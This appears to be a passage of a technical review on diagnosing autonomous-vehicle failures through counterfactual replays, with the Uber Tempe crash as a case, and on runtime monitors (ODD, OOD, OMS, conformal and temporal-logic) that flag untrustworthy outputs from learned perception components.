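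The perfect score on components is less informative than it looks because seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner, so a tool that always output "planner" would have got seven right. The evidence on perception and prediction comes almost entirely from injected faults, with one faulty module in each case.

Replacing a component with a perfect substitute can also identify it as the cause of a failure that no real version of it could have prevented. If the simulator reports a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the car stops in the replay, and the tool returns perception as the cause although no sensor could have detected her. The first step has a similar weakness. If someone runs out five metres ahead of a fast car, the collision occurs even when every module except the planner is perfect, so the algorithm returns the planner although it could not have prevented the collision.

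Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a way to check for unavoidable collisions that doesn't require an ideal planner. They rewind the simulation to shortly before the collision, by at least the car's minimum reaction time, and rerun it with either different settings for the same planner or a separate agent trained to avoid collisions. If any rerun avoids the collision, it was avoidable, but if none does, a better, untried planner might still have avoided it. Other vehicles in their simulator react to the car's new behavior, whereas other road users in the tests of Wan and colleagues follow set paths.

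### Two errors at once

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The planner starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 20 metres and asks for a constant deceleration of 6 m/s², which stops the car in about 16 metres. On this occasion perception overestimates the distance by 10 metres, so braking starts 10 metres from the pedestrian. The control module also delivers only half the deceleration requested, which doubles the stopping distance. An engineer who replaces the modules gets these results:

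| Modules replaced | Braking starts at | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 32 m | Collision at 42 km/h |
| Perception | 20 m | 32 m | Collision at 31 km/h |
| Control | 10 m | 16 m | Collision at 31 km/h |
| Both | 20 m | 16 m | Car stops 4 m short |

The algorithm rules out the planner because the car stops when every other module works perfectly. It then corrects one module at a time, finds that the car still collides in every case, and returns nothing, yet either error alone would have caused a collision.

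Lawyers and philosophers have long known about this problem with defining a cause as something without which the outcome would not have happened. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The distance error, the car's speed and the pedestrian's position form such a set, and they would not be sufficient without the error. The same reasoning applies to the weak braking, so both are causes under Wright's definition.

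The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach that verdict differently, by letting an investigator vary other factors first. If the brakes are repaired, the distance error alone decides whether the car hits the pedestrian, so the error is a cause. A similar argument applies to the brakes. Halpern later tightened the definition so that an investigator may hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. Under that definition, the two errors are parts of one joint cause.

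These theories also separate cases that look identical in yes-or-no replays. In a variant of the example, the detector misses the pedestrian completely, so the planner never requests braking and the weak brakes have no effect. The car still hits the pedestrian unless the engineer replaces both modules, but this time only the detector caused the collision. Halpern's definition gives this answer if the engineer holds fixed the fact that the brakes never fell short of a request. Correcting the detector then prevents the collision, while correcting the brakes does not. The engineer would learn this fact from the message log, which contains no braking request.

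For a system with four replaceable modules, the practical remedy is to test combinations of replacements, since there are only sixteen, including the original system. It also helps to measure impact speed, not just whether a collision occurred. In the table, each replacement lowers the impact speed by 11 km/h, which shows that each module has an influence even though neither replacement prevents the collision.

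The opposite case, in which the collision happens only if both modules err, is easier to overlook because the algorithm does return an answer. Correcting either module would prevent the collision, but the algorithm tests perception first and stops at the first success, so it would return perception and never test prediction.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty component. They argue that some driverless cars cover up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, so the chance of a particular bug occurring in a given mile is below 1 in 18,000. The chance of two independent bugs occurring together is roughly the square of that. This argument works for rare and independent bugs, but a learned detector makes errors routinely, and fog can degrade several modules at once. A design flaw is also present on every mile, and a single error elsewhere is enough to make it dangerous.

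### Working from the recording alone

ACAV relies on what the recording shows happened next, rather than on replays. If the car predicted, four seconds before a collision, that a truck would turn off, the rest of the recording contains the path the truck actually took.

For each suspicious moment, the tool plots the planned distance along the route against time. Another vehicle appears on this graph as a block covering the stretch of road it occupies and the time it spends there. A plan that runs through a block leads to a collision. The tool first checks whether the car had classed the other vehicle as one to ignore. It then checks whether the plan avoids the predicted block but runs through the actual one, which indicates a wrong prediction. If the prediction was right, it looks for a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, and then for an unsafe speed plan. If the plan was sound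 but the car did not follow it, the tool diagnoses loss of control.

Sun and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, an automated search for dangerous scenarios produced 110 usable collision recordings from Apollo, and ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of them. The other seven were light scrapes. Because every collision took place in rain or snow, ACAV reported loss of control in all 103, which gives an engineer little help in telling them apart.

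In the second study, Sun and colleagues injected eight kinds of fault, two in prediction and six in planning, so the cause of each collision was known. They collected 1,206 collision recordings. Precision was 100% for both modules, so ACAV was right whenever it identified the injected fault as the main cause. Recall, the share of fault-caused collisions in which ACAV identified the fault, was 95.97% for prediction and 82.56% for planning. It was lowest, at 73.98%, for a fault that made the car follow vehicles that were about to stop. In total, ACAV missed the injected fault in 142 recordings, but it reported closely related events in 105 of them.

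These results call for caution because some of the faults are crude, such as one that makes the car ignore every vehicle, and real prediction errors are usually subtler. The evaluation also treated the event that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause, but a brief error at a bad moment can matter more than a long one. The largest gap for learned detectors is that none of ACAV's five diagnoses is a perception error. The tool also never reruns the drive, so it cannot confirm that a correct prediction would have prevented the collision.

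### Changing the surroundings and the settings

ROCAS also uses replays, but without perfect substitutes. It looks for the smallest changes that would have prevented an accident, first in the car's surroundings and then in its software settings.

One of the accidents ROCAS analyses involves LAV, a research driving system that stops suddenly in the middle of a roundabout. A red truck is visible ahead, and a network that estimates the need to brake gives a probability of about 0.2, apparently because the truck looks a little like a red light. LAV brakes hard whenever this probability exceeds 0.1. ROCAS replays the drive and searches for a minimal change to the surroundings that prevents the stop, such as a different speed, position or colour for another vehicle. Removing the truck prevents it, so ROCAS calls the truck the triggering entity.

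The search also produces a second drive that is nearly identical but has no accident. ROCAS compares the messages in the two drives, channel by channel, and works back from the control commands to find the module whose output diverged first. It then searches only that module's settings for a small change that prevents the accident without altering the car's earlier behaviour. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through every module found nothing in twelve hours. In the roundabout, the setting is the braking threshold, which turned the network's mistaken but low output into an emergency stop.

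Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated cases from earlier research and grouped them into twelve types. Seven types come from Apollo and five from LAV:

- Two are prediction failures. Apollo treats a slowly moving car as stationary, and LAV mispredicts the path of a cyclist beside it.
- Six are planning failures, including overtaking a vehicle that is turning left, wavering between overtaking and yielding, and misjudging the space around large trucks.
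- Two are perception failures, in which LAV stops for the red truck or for a traffic light that applies to another road.
- Two are types for which ROCAS found no faulty setting. In one, other vehicles hit Apollo from the side or from behind. In the other, LAV has no feasible route and drives into a kerb or vegetation.

ROCAS identified what triggered the last two types but found no setting to change, because the software had no function for avoiding those collisions. Three of the twelve types account for 116 of the 144 cases.

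Changing a setting can prevent an accident even if that setting was not at fault. Apollo treated the slow car as stationary because it was moving at 0.98 m/s and the threshold was 0.99, so lowering the threshold looks like a reasonable repair. For the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised LAV's braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. That prevents the unwanted stop, but it could also keep the car from braking for a real red light if the network was only 80% sure of it. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered drives and found higher success rates than before, but those drives were variations on the original accidents, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary junctions. Because a network's weights are not settings, ROCAS can identify the perception module but not the flaw in its training. With an end-to-end network, it can identify only the triggering entity.

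### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's test software struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car had been travelling at about 72 km/h, and its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's timeline gives the software's classification of her and the path it predicted:

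| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

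The component erred by repeatedly changing its classification of Herzberg. The NTSB does not specify which parts of the perception system were learned. The effect of this error depended on how engineers had designed other parts of the software. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It assumed that an object newly classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that one classified as "other" would stay still. The sensors followed Herzberg across the road for several seconds, but each time her classification changed, the software made a new prediction that ignored her earlier sideways movement.

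The software assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The software could still extrapolate from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian.

Wan and colleagues use this crash to motivate their method, though their experiments are on Apollo. An engineer can work through two of the replacements on paper using the NTSB's description. With a correct and stable classification, the software would probably have extrapolated Herzberg's movement and predicted that she would cross the car's path. With the same wrong classifications but an intact tracking history, it might well have predicted this too, although the assumption about lanes would have made that prediction less likely. If either correction is enough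 on its own, the algorithm would return perception only because it tests perception first.

The prediction had to be right early for the car to stop in time. Uber's software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in a little over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle would have left just enough room. By 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed her partly in the car's path, it was too late to stop, though slowing down might still have given her time to get clear.

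The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, then held back its braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression and had introduced it because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

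A replay that checks only whether the collision still happens would show no effect from action suppression, because the car could no longer have stopped in time. But a rough calculation suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 55 km/h within the software's limits, or to below 30 km/h if the software could have applied its full 7 m/s² immediately. How much the suppression mattered therefore depended on another design choice, the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

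Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. In its final report, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. This is a kind of counterfactual replay, but it comes from the company and compares two whole versions of the system. Uber had changed how the software combined sensor data, used tracking history and responded to emergencies, so the result cannot show how much any one change contributed.

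The NTSB named the operator, rather than a software module, as the probable cause of the crash, and treated Uber, the state of Arizona and the pedestrian as contributing factors. Green objects to this finding in *Death By Uber 4*. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This conclusion is also a counterfactual judgement, and it is compatible with the ones about the software.

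An engineer deciding what to repair has to consider which change would also prevent other crashes. Training the classifier on more examples of people pushing bicycles would help mainly in that situation, whereas keeping the tracking history would help with any moving object whose classification keeps changing.

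## Detecting when a component's output should not be trusted

An investigator can replay a crash with the correct output in place of the wrong one, but a monitor in a moving vehicle has to rely on indirect signs of trouble. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the sign they look for:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is meant to work.
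- An OOD monitor looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to train the component.
- An OMS monitor looks for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which this particular model gives a wrong output, whether or not they are unusual.

They use the name OOD only for monitors that read just the input. They count any monitor that reads activations or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an odd pattern of activations could come from a strange image or from the network's mishandling of an ordinary one. Much of the literature calls these OMS monitors OOD detectors too.

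One example of a learned component is a network that draws a box around the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. Other software then works out the aircraft's position from the box.

### A rule on position and attitude

The runway detector's ODD requires a runway with the usual painted markings, fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of limits on position and attitude:

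| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor reads the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors, converts them into these six quantities, and rejects the image if any is out of range. For example, it rejects an image taken while the aircraft is banked at 12 degrees, even if the image is sharp.

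Engineers can verify such a rule by conventional methods because nothing in it is learned. But it covers only conditions that some sensor measures. The images in the experiment came without weather data, so the monitor checks only the cone and would accept an image full of fog. The monitor also needs more accurate position data as the aircraft gets closer, because four degrees to the side is roughly 390 metres at a distance of 3 nautical miles but only about 10 metres at 0.08 nautical miles.

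### Limits on image properties

The OOD monitor in the same study uses four simple properties of the image:

1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, to each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.
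4. During operation, compute the same four properties and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

The monitor checks one property at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. It also does not check what the image shows, so a motorway photographed in normal light would pass. Detecting unfamiliar content usually takes a second network, such as an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training set.

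### A box around the activations

The OMS monitor compares the network's activations with those that accompanied correct detections in the past:

1. Run the trained detector on the training images and record the activations in its last layer for every runway it finds.
2. Discard the activations from wrong detections.
3. Group the remaining activation vectors into clusters, and record the lowest and highest value of each activation in each cluster. These limits define a box.
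4. During operation, accept a detection if its activations fall inside one of the boxes, and reject it otherwise.

Suppose there are only two activations, and a cluster of correct detections ranges from 2 to 5 on the first and from 0 to 1 on the second. The monitor would accept a new detection at (4, 0.5) and reject one at (4, 3). Clustering matters because a single box around all the correct detections would contain a lot of empty space.

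Step 2 is easy to overlook because a monitor meant to recognise the training distribution would use all the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this step with a box monitor on image classifiers. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers and can stretch a box considerably. Discarding misclassified images raised the share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

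Other OMS monitors use the network's confidence score, the disagreement between several networks, or the consistency of successive outputs. A consistency check might raise an alarm when an object's label keeps changing or when a detected car vanishes for a single frame.

### Conformal anomaly detection

The limits on brightness and the other properties are only as good as the fitted curves. Conformal anomaly detection needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Engineers set aside n calibration images that they did not use for training and choose a nonconformity score, a number that should be higher for stranger inputs, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The monitor then computes a p-value for each new image:

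p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p = 5/1000 = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below a chosen level ε, such as 0.01.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the scores, so the chance of an alarm is at most ε. This holds however badly the engineers chose the score, even if it is a random number. The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary images but does not ensure that the monitor catches dangerous ones.

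Video frames also fit the assumption poorly, because neighbouring frames resemble each other far more than they resemble calibration images from other drives. As a result, false alarms tend to come in bunches. A car might go an hour without a false alarm and then get them continuously on a harmless street with unusual lighting.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University used conformal anomaly detection on an emergency-braking system in a driving simulator. Their anomaly score uses both the camera image and the network's distance estimate, so it can in principle detect an implausible estimate even when the image is ordinary. They reported few false alarms, and each check finished before the next image was due. In related work on traffic signs, the system takes another camera image to refine an uncertain classification. Another of their detectors identifies the image feature most likely responsible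 for an anomaly, which helps the system choose a suitable mitigation.

### Monitors trained on degraded data

Engineers can also train a monitor on examples of the conditions in which a component performs badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a seven-step process and try it on a network that reads speed-limit signs:

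1. Identify conditions likely to impair the component, and find transformations that imitate them. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its intensity. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours.
2. Apply every combination of intensities to a set of clean images. Five levels of haze and five of blur turned 4,110 images into 25 degraded sets with 102,750 images in all.
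3. Measure the component's accuracy on each set. It was 98% on the original images.
4. Label each set with an operating mode. Above 70% accuracy the car drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person. This gave 15, 7 and 3 sets.
5. Combine the labelled images and divide them into training and test data.
6. Train a second network to predict the operating mode from the image alone.
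7. Test the second network on the images held back.

The monitor chose the right mode for 92% of the test images. A monitor that always chose normal driving would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 sets had that label. The result is probably optimistic because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test data, so the same sign could appear in both with different levels of blur. The test data also contained only the kinds of haze and blur that were in the training data.

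The labels describe conditions rather than individual errors. If the component correctly reads 35% of the signs in a heavily blurred set, every image in that set is still labelled "stop", including the ones it read correctly. Such labels are useful for deciding how fast to drive in fog, but not for deciding whether to trust a single reading. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning, which would also reduce false alarms.

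### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring is based on the idea that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD monitoring is a poor substitute for detecting errors. An OOD monitor can reject unfamiliar inputs that the network could have handled, which reduces the system's availability, and it can miss errors on familiar inputs.

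The boundary of the training distribution is unclear. In one test, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, as a set of photographs was brightened in steps. It is hard to say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution. The classifier's answer for a given photograph, however, is either right or wrong, and anyone with labelled data can check which.

Their experiments covered 54 scenarios, using three sets of small labelled images and two kinds of network that other researchers had trained on each set. They tested each network against nine threats: three collections of unfamiliar objects, three kinds of image corruption (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause an error. They first asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. No such detector exists, but they could simulate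 one because they knew which images came from the threat sets.

In the scenarios with unfamiliar objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on corrupted images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of familiar images and every image of an object it was never trained to name. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, as might happen on a normal day, the same detector catches 11%, because nearly all the errors are on familiar images.

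Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors and found that their ranking changed with the goal. The box monitor caught the largest share of the networks' errors but did not stand out when the goal was to recognise OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor from published OOD scores could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

These results concern how engineers should evaluate monitors, and OOD monitors can still be useful. A monitor that reads only the image can reject it before the network runs. If a monitor instead relies on the network's activations, the same fog or noise that causes the network to fail may also distort those activations, so both could fail together.

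### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An engineer comparing monitors needs to know what each one prevents, what it misses and what it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper from the same research group, define a measure for each. Let S be a score for how safely the system behaves after an output, and M a score for how well it carries out its task. Averaged over all inputs,

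safety gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it),

residual hazard = S(with a perfect component) − S(with the monitor),

availability cost = M(without the monitor) − M(with it).

In the simplest version, every accepted error counts as one unit of hazard and every rejected correct output as one unit of lost availability. Suppose a detector processes 100 images:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
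| Output correct | 66 | 14 |
| Output wrong | 8 | 12 |

The safety gain is 12/100 = 0.12, the residual hazard is 8/100 = 0.08 and the availability cost is 14/100 = 0.14. The first two always add up to the component's original error rate, here 0.20. A monitor that rejected everything would have a residual hazard of zero and an availability cost of 0.80. This monitor rejects 26 images, of which 12 are errors, while 26 images chosen at random would contain about 5 errors.

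The simple version treats all errors alike, although reading a stop sign as a speed limit is far worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. (Task-aware monitors, which raise an alarm only when an error matters to what the system is about to do, try to take this into account.) It also ignores what happens after the alarm. Guerin and colleagues showed how much that can matter in a simulated street where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The car's monitor checked the contrast of the image and the consistency of detections between frames, and the car stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm. They ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image fault and scored the monitor first on individual images and then on whether the car hit the pedestrian:

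| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On the first measure, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little downside. On the second, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%. Once the car stopped, it could not start again during that run, so one false alarm in 220 frames was enough to end the trip. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less driving time.

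In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from a camera image. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately, but 0.108 when they scored only the site where the drone landed. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous if the remaining options are worse.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the simple version of the three measures to the runway detector and its monitors. Their images come from LARD, a public collection of landing approaches. The training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, but the researchers kept only the 7,868 (64%) that were inside the landing cone. They trained a small, fast object detector on 6,410 of these images, showing 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, showing five different runways, for validation. Splitting the data by runway prevented near-identical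 views from appearing in both sets.

The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, with one runway in each image. An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. For a match, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the more usual 50%.

The monitors work in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checks the image. The detector runs on images that pass both checks, and the OMS monitor then checks the activations that produced the detector's output. The ODD and OOD checks take little compute and run first because they don't need the detector.

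Without any monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
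| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together removed about half of the errors. Each pair of monitors had a safety gain nearly equal to the sum of its members' separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

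Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and removed 48% of the errors, but rejecting 41% of the images at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. Outputs that passed all three checks were still wrong 17.7% of the time. Only the OMS monitor clearly did better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor, both barely above the overall error rate. The nearly additive gains do not show that each monitor catches its own kind of error, because three monitors that raised alarms independently would have produced about the same total.

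The ODD monitor's purpose is to keep the system within conditions for which engineers have evidence. A correct output outside those conditions may be luck, so rejecting it is intended behaviour and should not count against the monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

The results also suggest that a very simple rule might catch errors that a box monitor cannot. The detector's published precision and recall imply about 260 false boxes, but about 450 images contained errors, so in nearly 190 images the detector must have missed the runway without drawing any box. That leaves a box monitor with no activations to check. Because every test image shows a runway, a rule that rejected empty outputs would have caught all of these errors, which affect more than 8% of the images, without rejecting any correct output. The safety gain from this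 rule alone would be close to that of all three monitors.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The ODD monitor could not respond because the position and attitude data stayed the same. These are some of the results for the other two:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Rejected by OOD monitor | Hazard left by OOD monitor | Hazard left by OMS monitor |
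|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.327 | 0.326 |

The OOD monitor removed nearly all the hazard from noise and fog by rejecting nearly every image with either, including the roughly 70% of images in light noise and heavy fog that the detector handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare. The monitor rejected about as many images with frosted blur as clean ones, although the detector's error rate nearly doubled on the blurred images, so frosted blur evidently leaves the four image properties within their normal limits.

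The OMS monitor missed most of the errors. Under heavy noise, only 36% of the images it rejected contained errors, compared with 82% of all images, so it did worse than rejecting images at random. Empty outputs may again be the reason, since noise severe enough to hide the runway would leave the monitor with nothing to check. The experiment supports placing an image check before the OMS monitor, but that check has to measure something that the corruption changes.

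### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

Many monitors output a score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold above which the system rejects the component's output. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting an average over all thresholds, which shows that a good threshold exists but not how to find it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose the threshold when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

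They tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor against nine threats of the kinds that Guérin and colleagues used. For each of the 216 cases, they tuned the threshold on four collections of images. The first contained only familiar images. The others added examples of the threat the monitor would face, examples of the other eight threats, or both.

They also had to define a good threshold. The F1 score, a common choice, combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. If 90% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything gets an F1 score of 0.95, and in 116 of 864 early trials the tuning chose exactly that. Dang and colleagues therefore tried balancing the numbers of correct and wrong outputs before using F1. As an alternative, they used the geometric mean

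g = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted),

which falls to zero if the monitor rejects everything. For the 100 images in the earlier table, g = √(0.60 × 0.825) ≈ 0.70. In their tests, balanced F1 produced more cautious monitors, while g rejected fewer correct outputs.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the threat that the monitor later faced. This result helps little with a monitor meant to catch unexpected threats, and engineers who had examples of the threat would normally also use them to train the component. Adding images of the eight other threats did not make up for leaving out the actual threat. When the tuning images already included those eight, adding the actual threat made no measurable difference, probably because its examples were a small part of the total.

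Dang and colleagues advise engineers who cannot predict the threat to tune on familiar images alone and maximise g. An example from their data suggests why tuning on a wide mixture of threats gives worse results. Some corrupted images look very strange but cause no error, while some adversarial images look normal but do cause one. Mixing them spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, so the best threshold for the mixture does not suit any single threat.

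Dang and colleagues leave open whether a narrower set of related threats would help. Vardal and colleagues' monitor depends on something like this, since it was trained only on haze and blur. Dang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on earlier evaluations in which researchers tuned and tested a monitor on the same kind of threat.

### Rules about sequences

Many requirements concern order and duration rather than a single moment. For example, a robot might have to hold an object until its gripper is over a box. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until", but checking this rule requires a way to tell at each step whether the robot is holding the object. Kapoor and colleagues use reference pictures when the system has no variable for this.

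Their method, Embedding Temporal Logic, uses a pretrained image network that turns each picture into a vector called an embedding, with similar scenes close together. An engineer supplies pictures of the condition of interest, such as a gripper that has not yet grasped the object. The condition counts as true at time t if

min ‖z(t) − z(g)‖ ≤ ε,

where z(t) is the embedding of the current image and the minimum is over the embeddings z(g) of the reference pictures. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "always not grasped" holds for three steps and fails at the fourth.

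Kapoor and colleagues set ε either by maximising the F1 score on labelled recordings or by a conformal method. In the conformal method, they find the largest distance at which the condition was really true in each calibration recording, then choose ε to cover a stated share of these distances. In a simple simulated navigation task, the conformal threshold raised the share of true arrivals that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but the share of its reported arrivals that were real fell from 87% to 79%.

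They also compared their method with two failure detectors for robots that learn from embeddings of successful runs. PCA-kmeans groups those embeddings into clusters and measures the distance from a new image to the nearest cluster. logpZO models the density of the embeddings and gives a high score to improbable ones. In three simulated manipulation tasks, the F1 scores were:

| Task | Embedding Temporal Logic | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
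|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (against the better of the two detectors) | 0.897 | 0.852 at most | 0.852 at most |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average over all three tasks | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

The hardest task was sorting blocks by colour, where Embedding Temporal Logic scored 0.593 and PCA-kmeans 0.585. Embedding Temporal Logic's average advantage is small, and it requires reference pictures chosen for each condition, whereas the other two detectors need only recordings of successful runs. On recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.813 over five tasks and got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes. In the fifth, the image network produced outputs that were too similar for different phases. A small vision-language model that answered questions about the same images averaged 0.390, though a larger model might have done better.

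SAFE, a failure detector from 2025 for vision-language-action policies, uses the policy's internal activations instead of a separate image network. It learns from successful and failed attempts and outputs a single score for how likely the current attempt is to fail. Its developers tested it on tasks absent from its training data, because a general-purpose robot will meet tasks with no recorded failures. They used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold.

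*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates a system's margin, which is how far it is from breaking a rule. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians and the nearest is 1.4 metres away, the margin is 0.4 metres. If the rule must hold throughout the last five steps, the margin is the smallest of the five steps' margins, and if it must hold in at least one of them, the margin is the largest. A network predicts margins from images, and conformal calibration supplies an allowance q for its errors. The monitor certifies that the rule is satisfied only if the predicted margin is at least q.

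One calibration can cover every rule that joins the same basic conditions with "and" or "or", because taking a minimum or maximum never magnifies an error. Operators can therefore change the rules without retraining the network. The calibration treats whole episodes as exchangeable rather than single frames, which avoids the problem of neighbouring frames being nearly identical.

The team compared two designs. One predicts the current margins at every step and combines them over time, while the other predicts the combined margin directly. In a simulated crossroads with pedestrians, the step-by-step design needed a smaller error allowance for a rule covering two steps (0.21 against 0.33). It needed a larger one for a rule covering 17 steps (2.25 against 0.56), because it has to allow for the worst error in 17 separate predictions.

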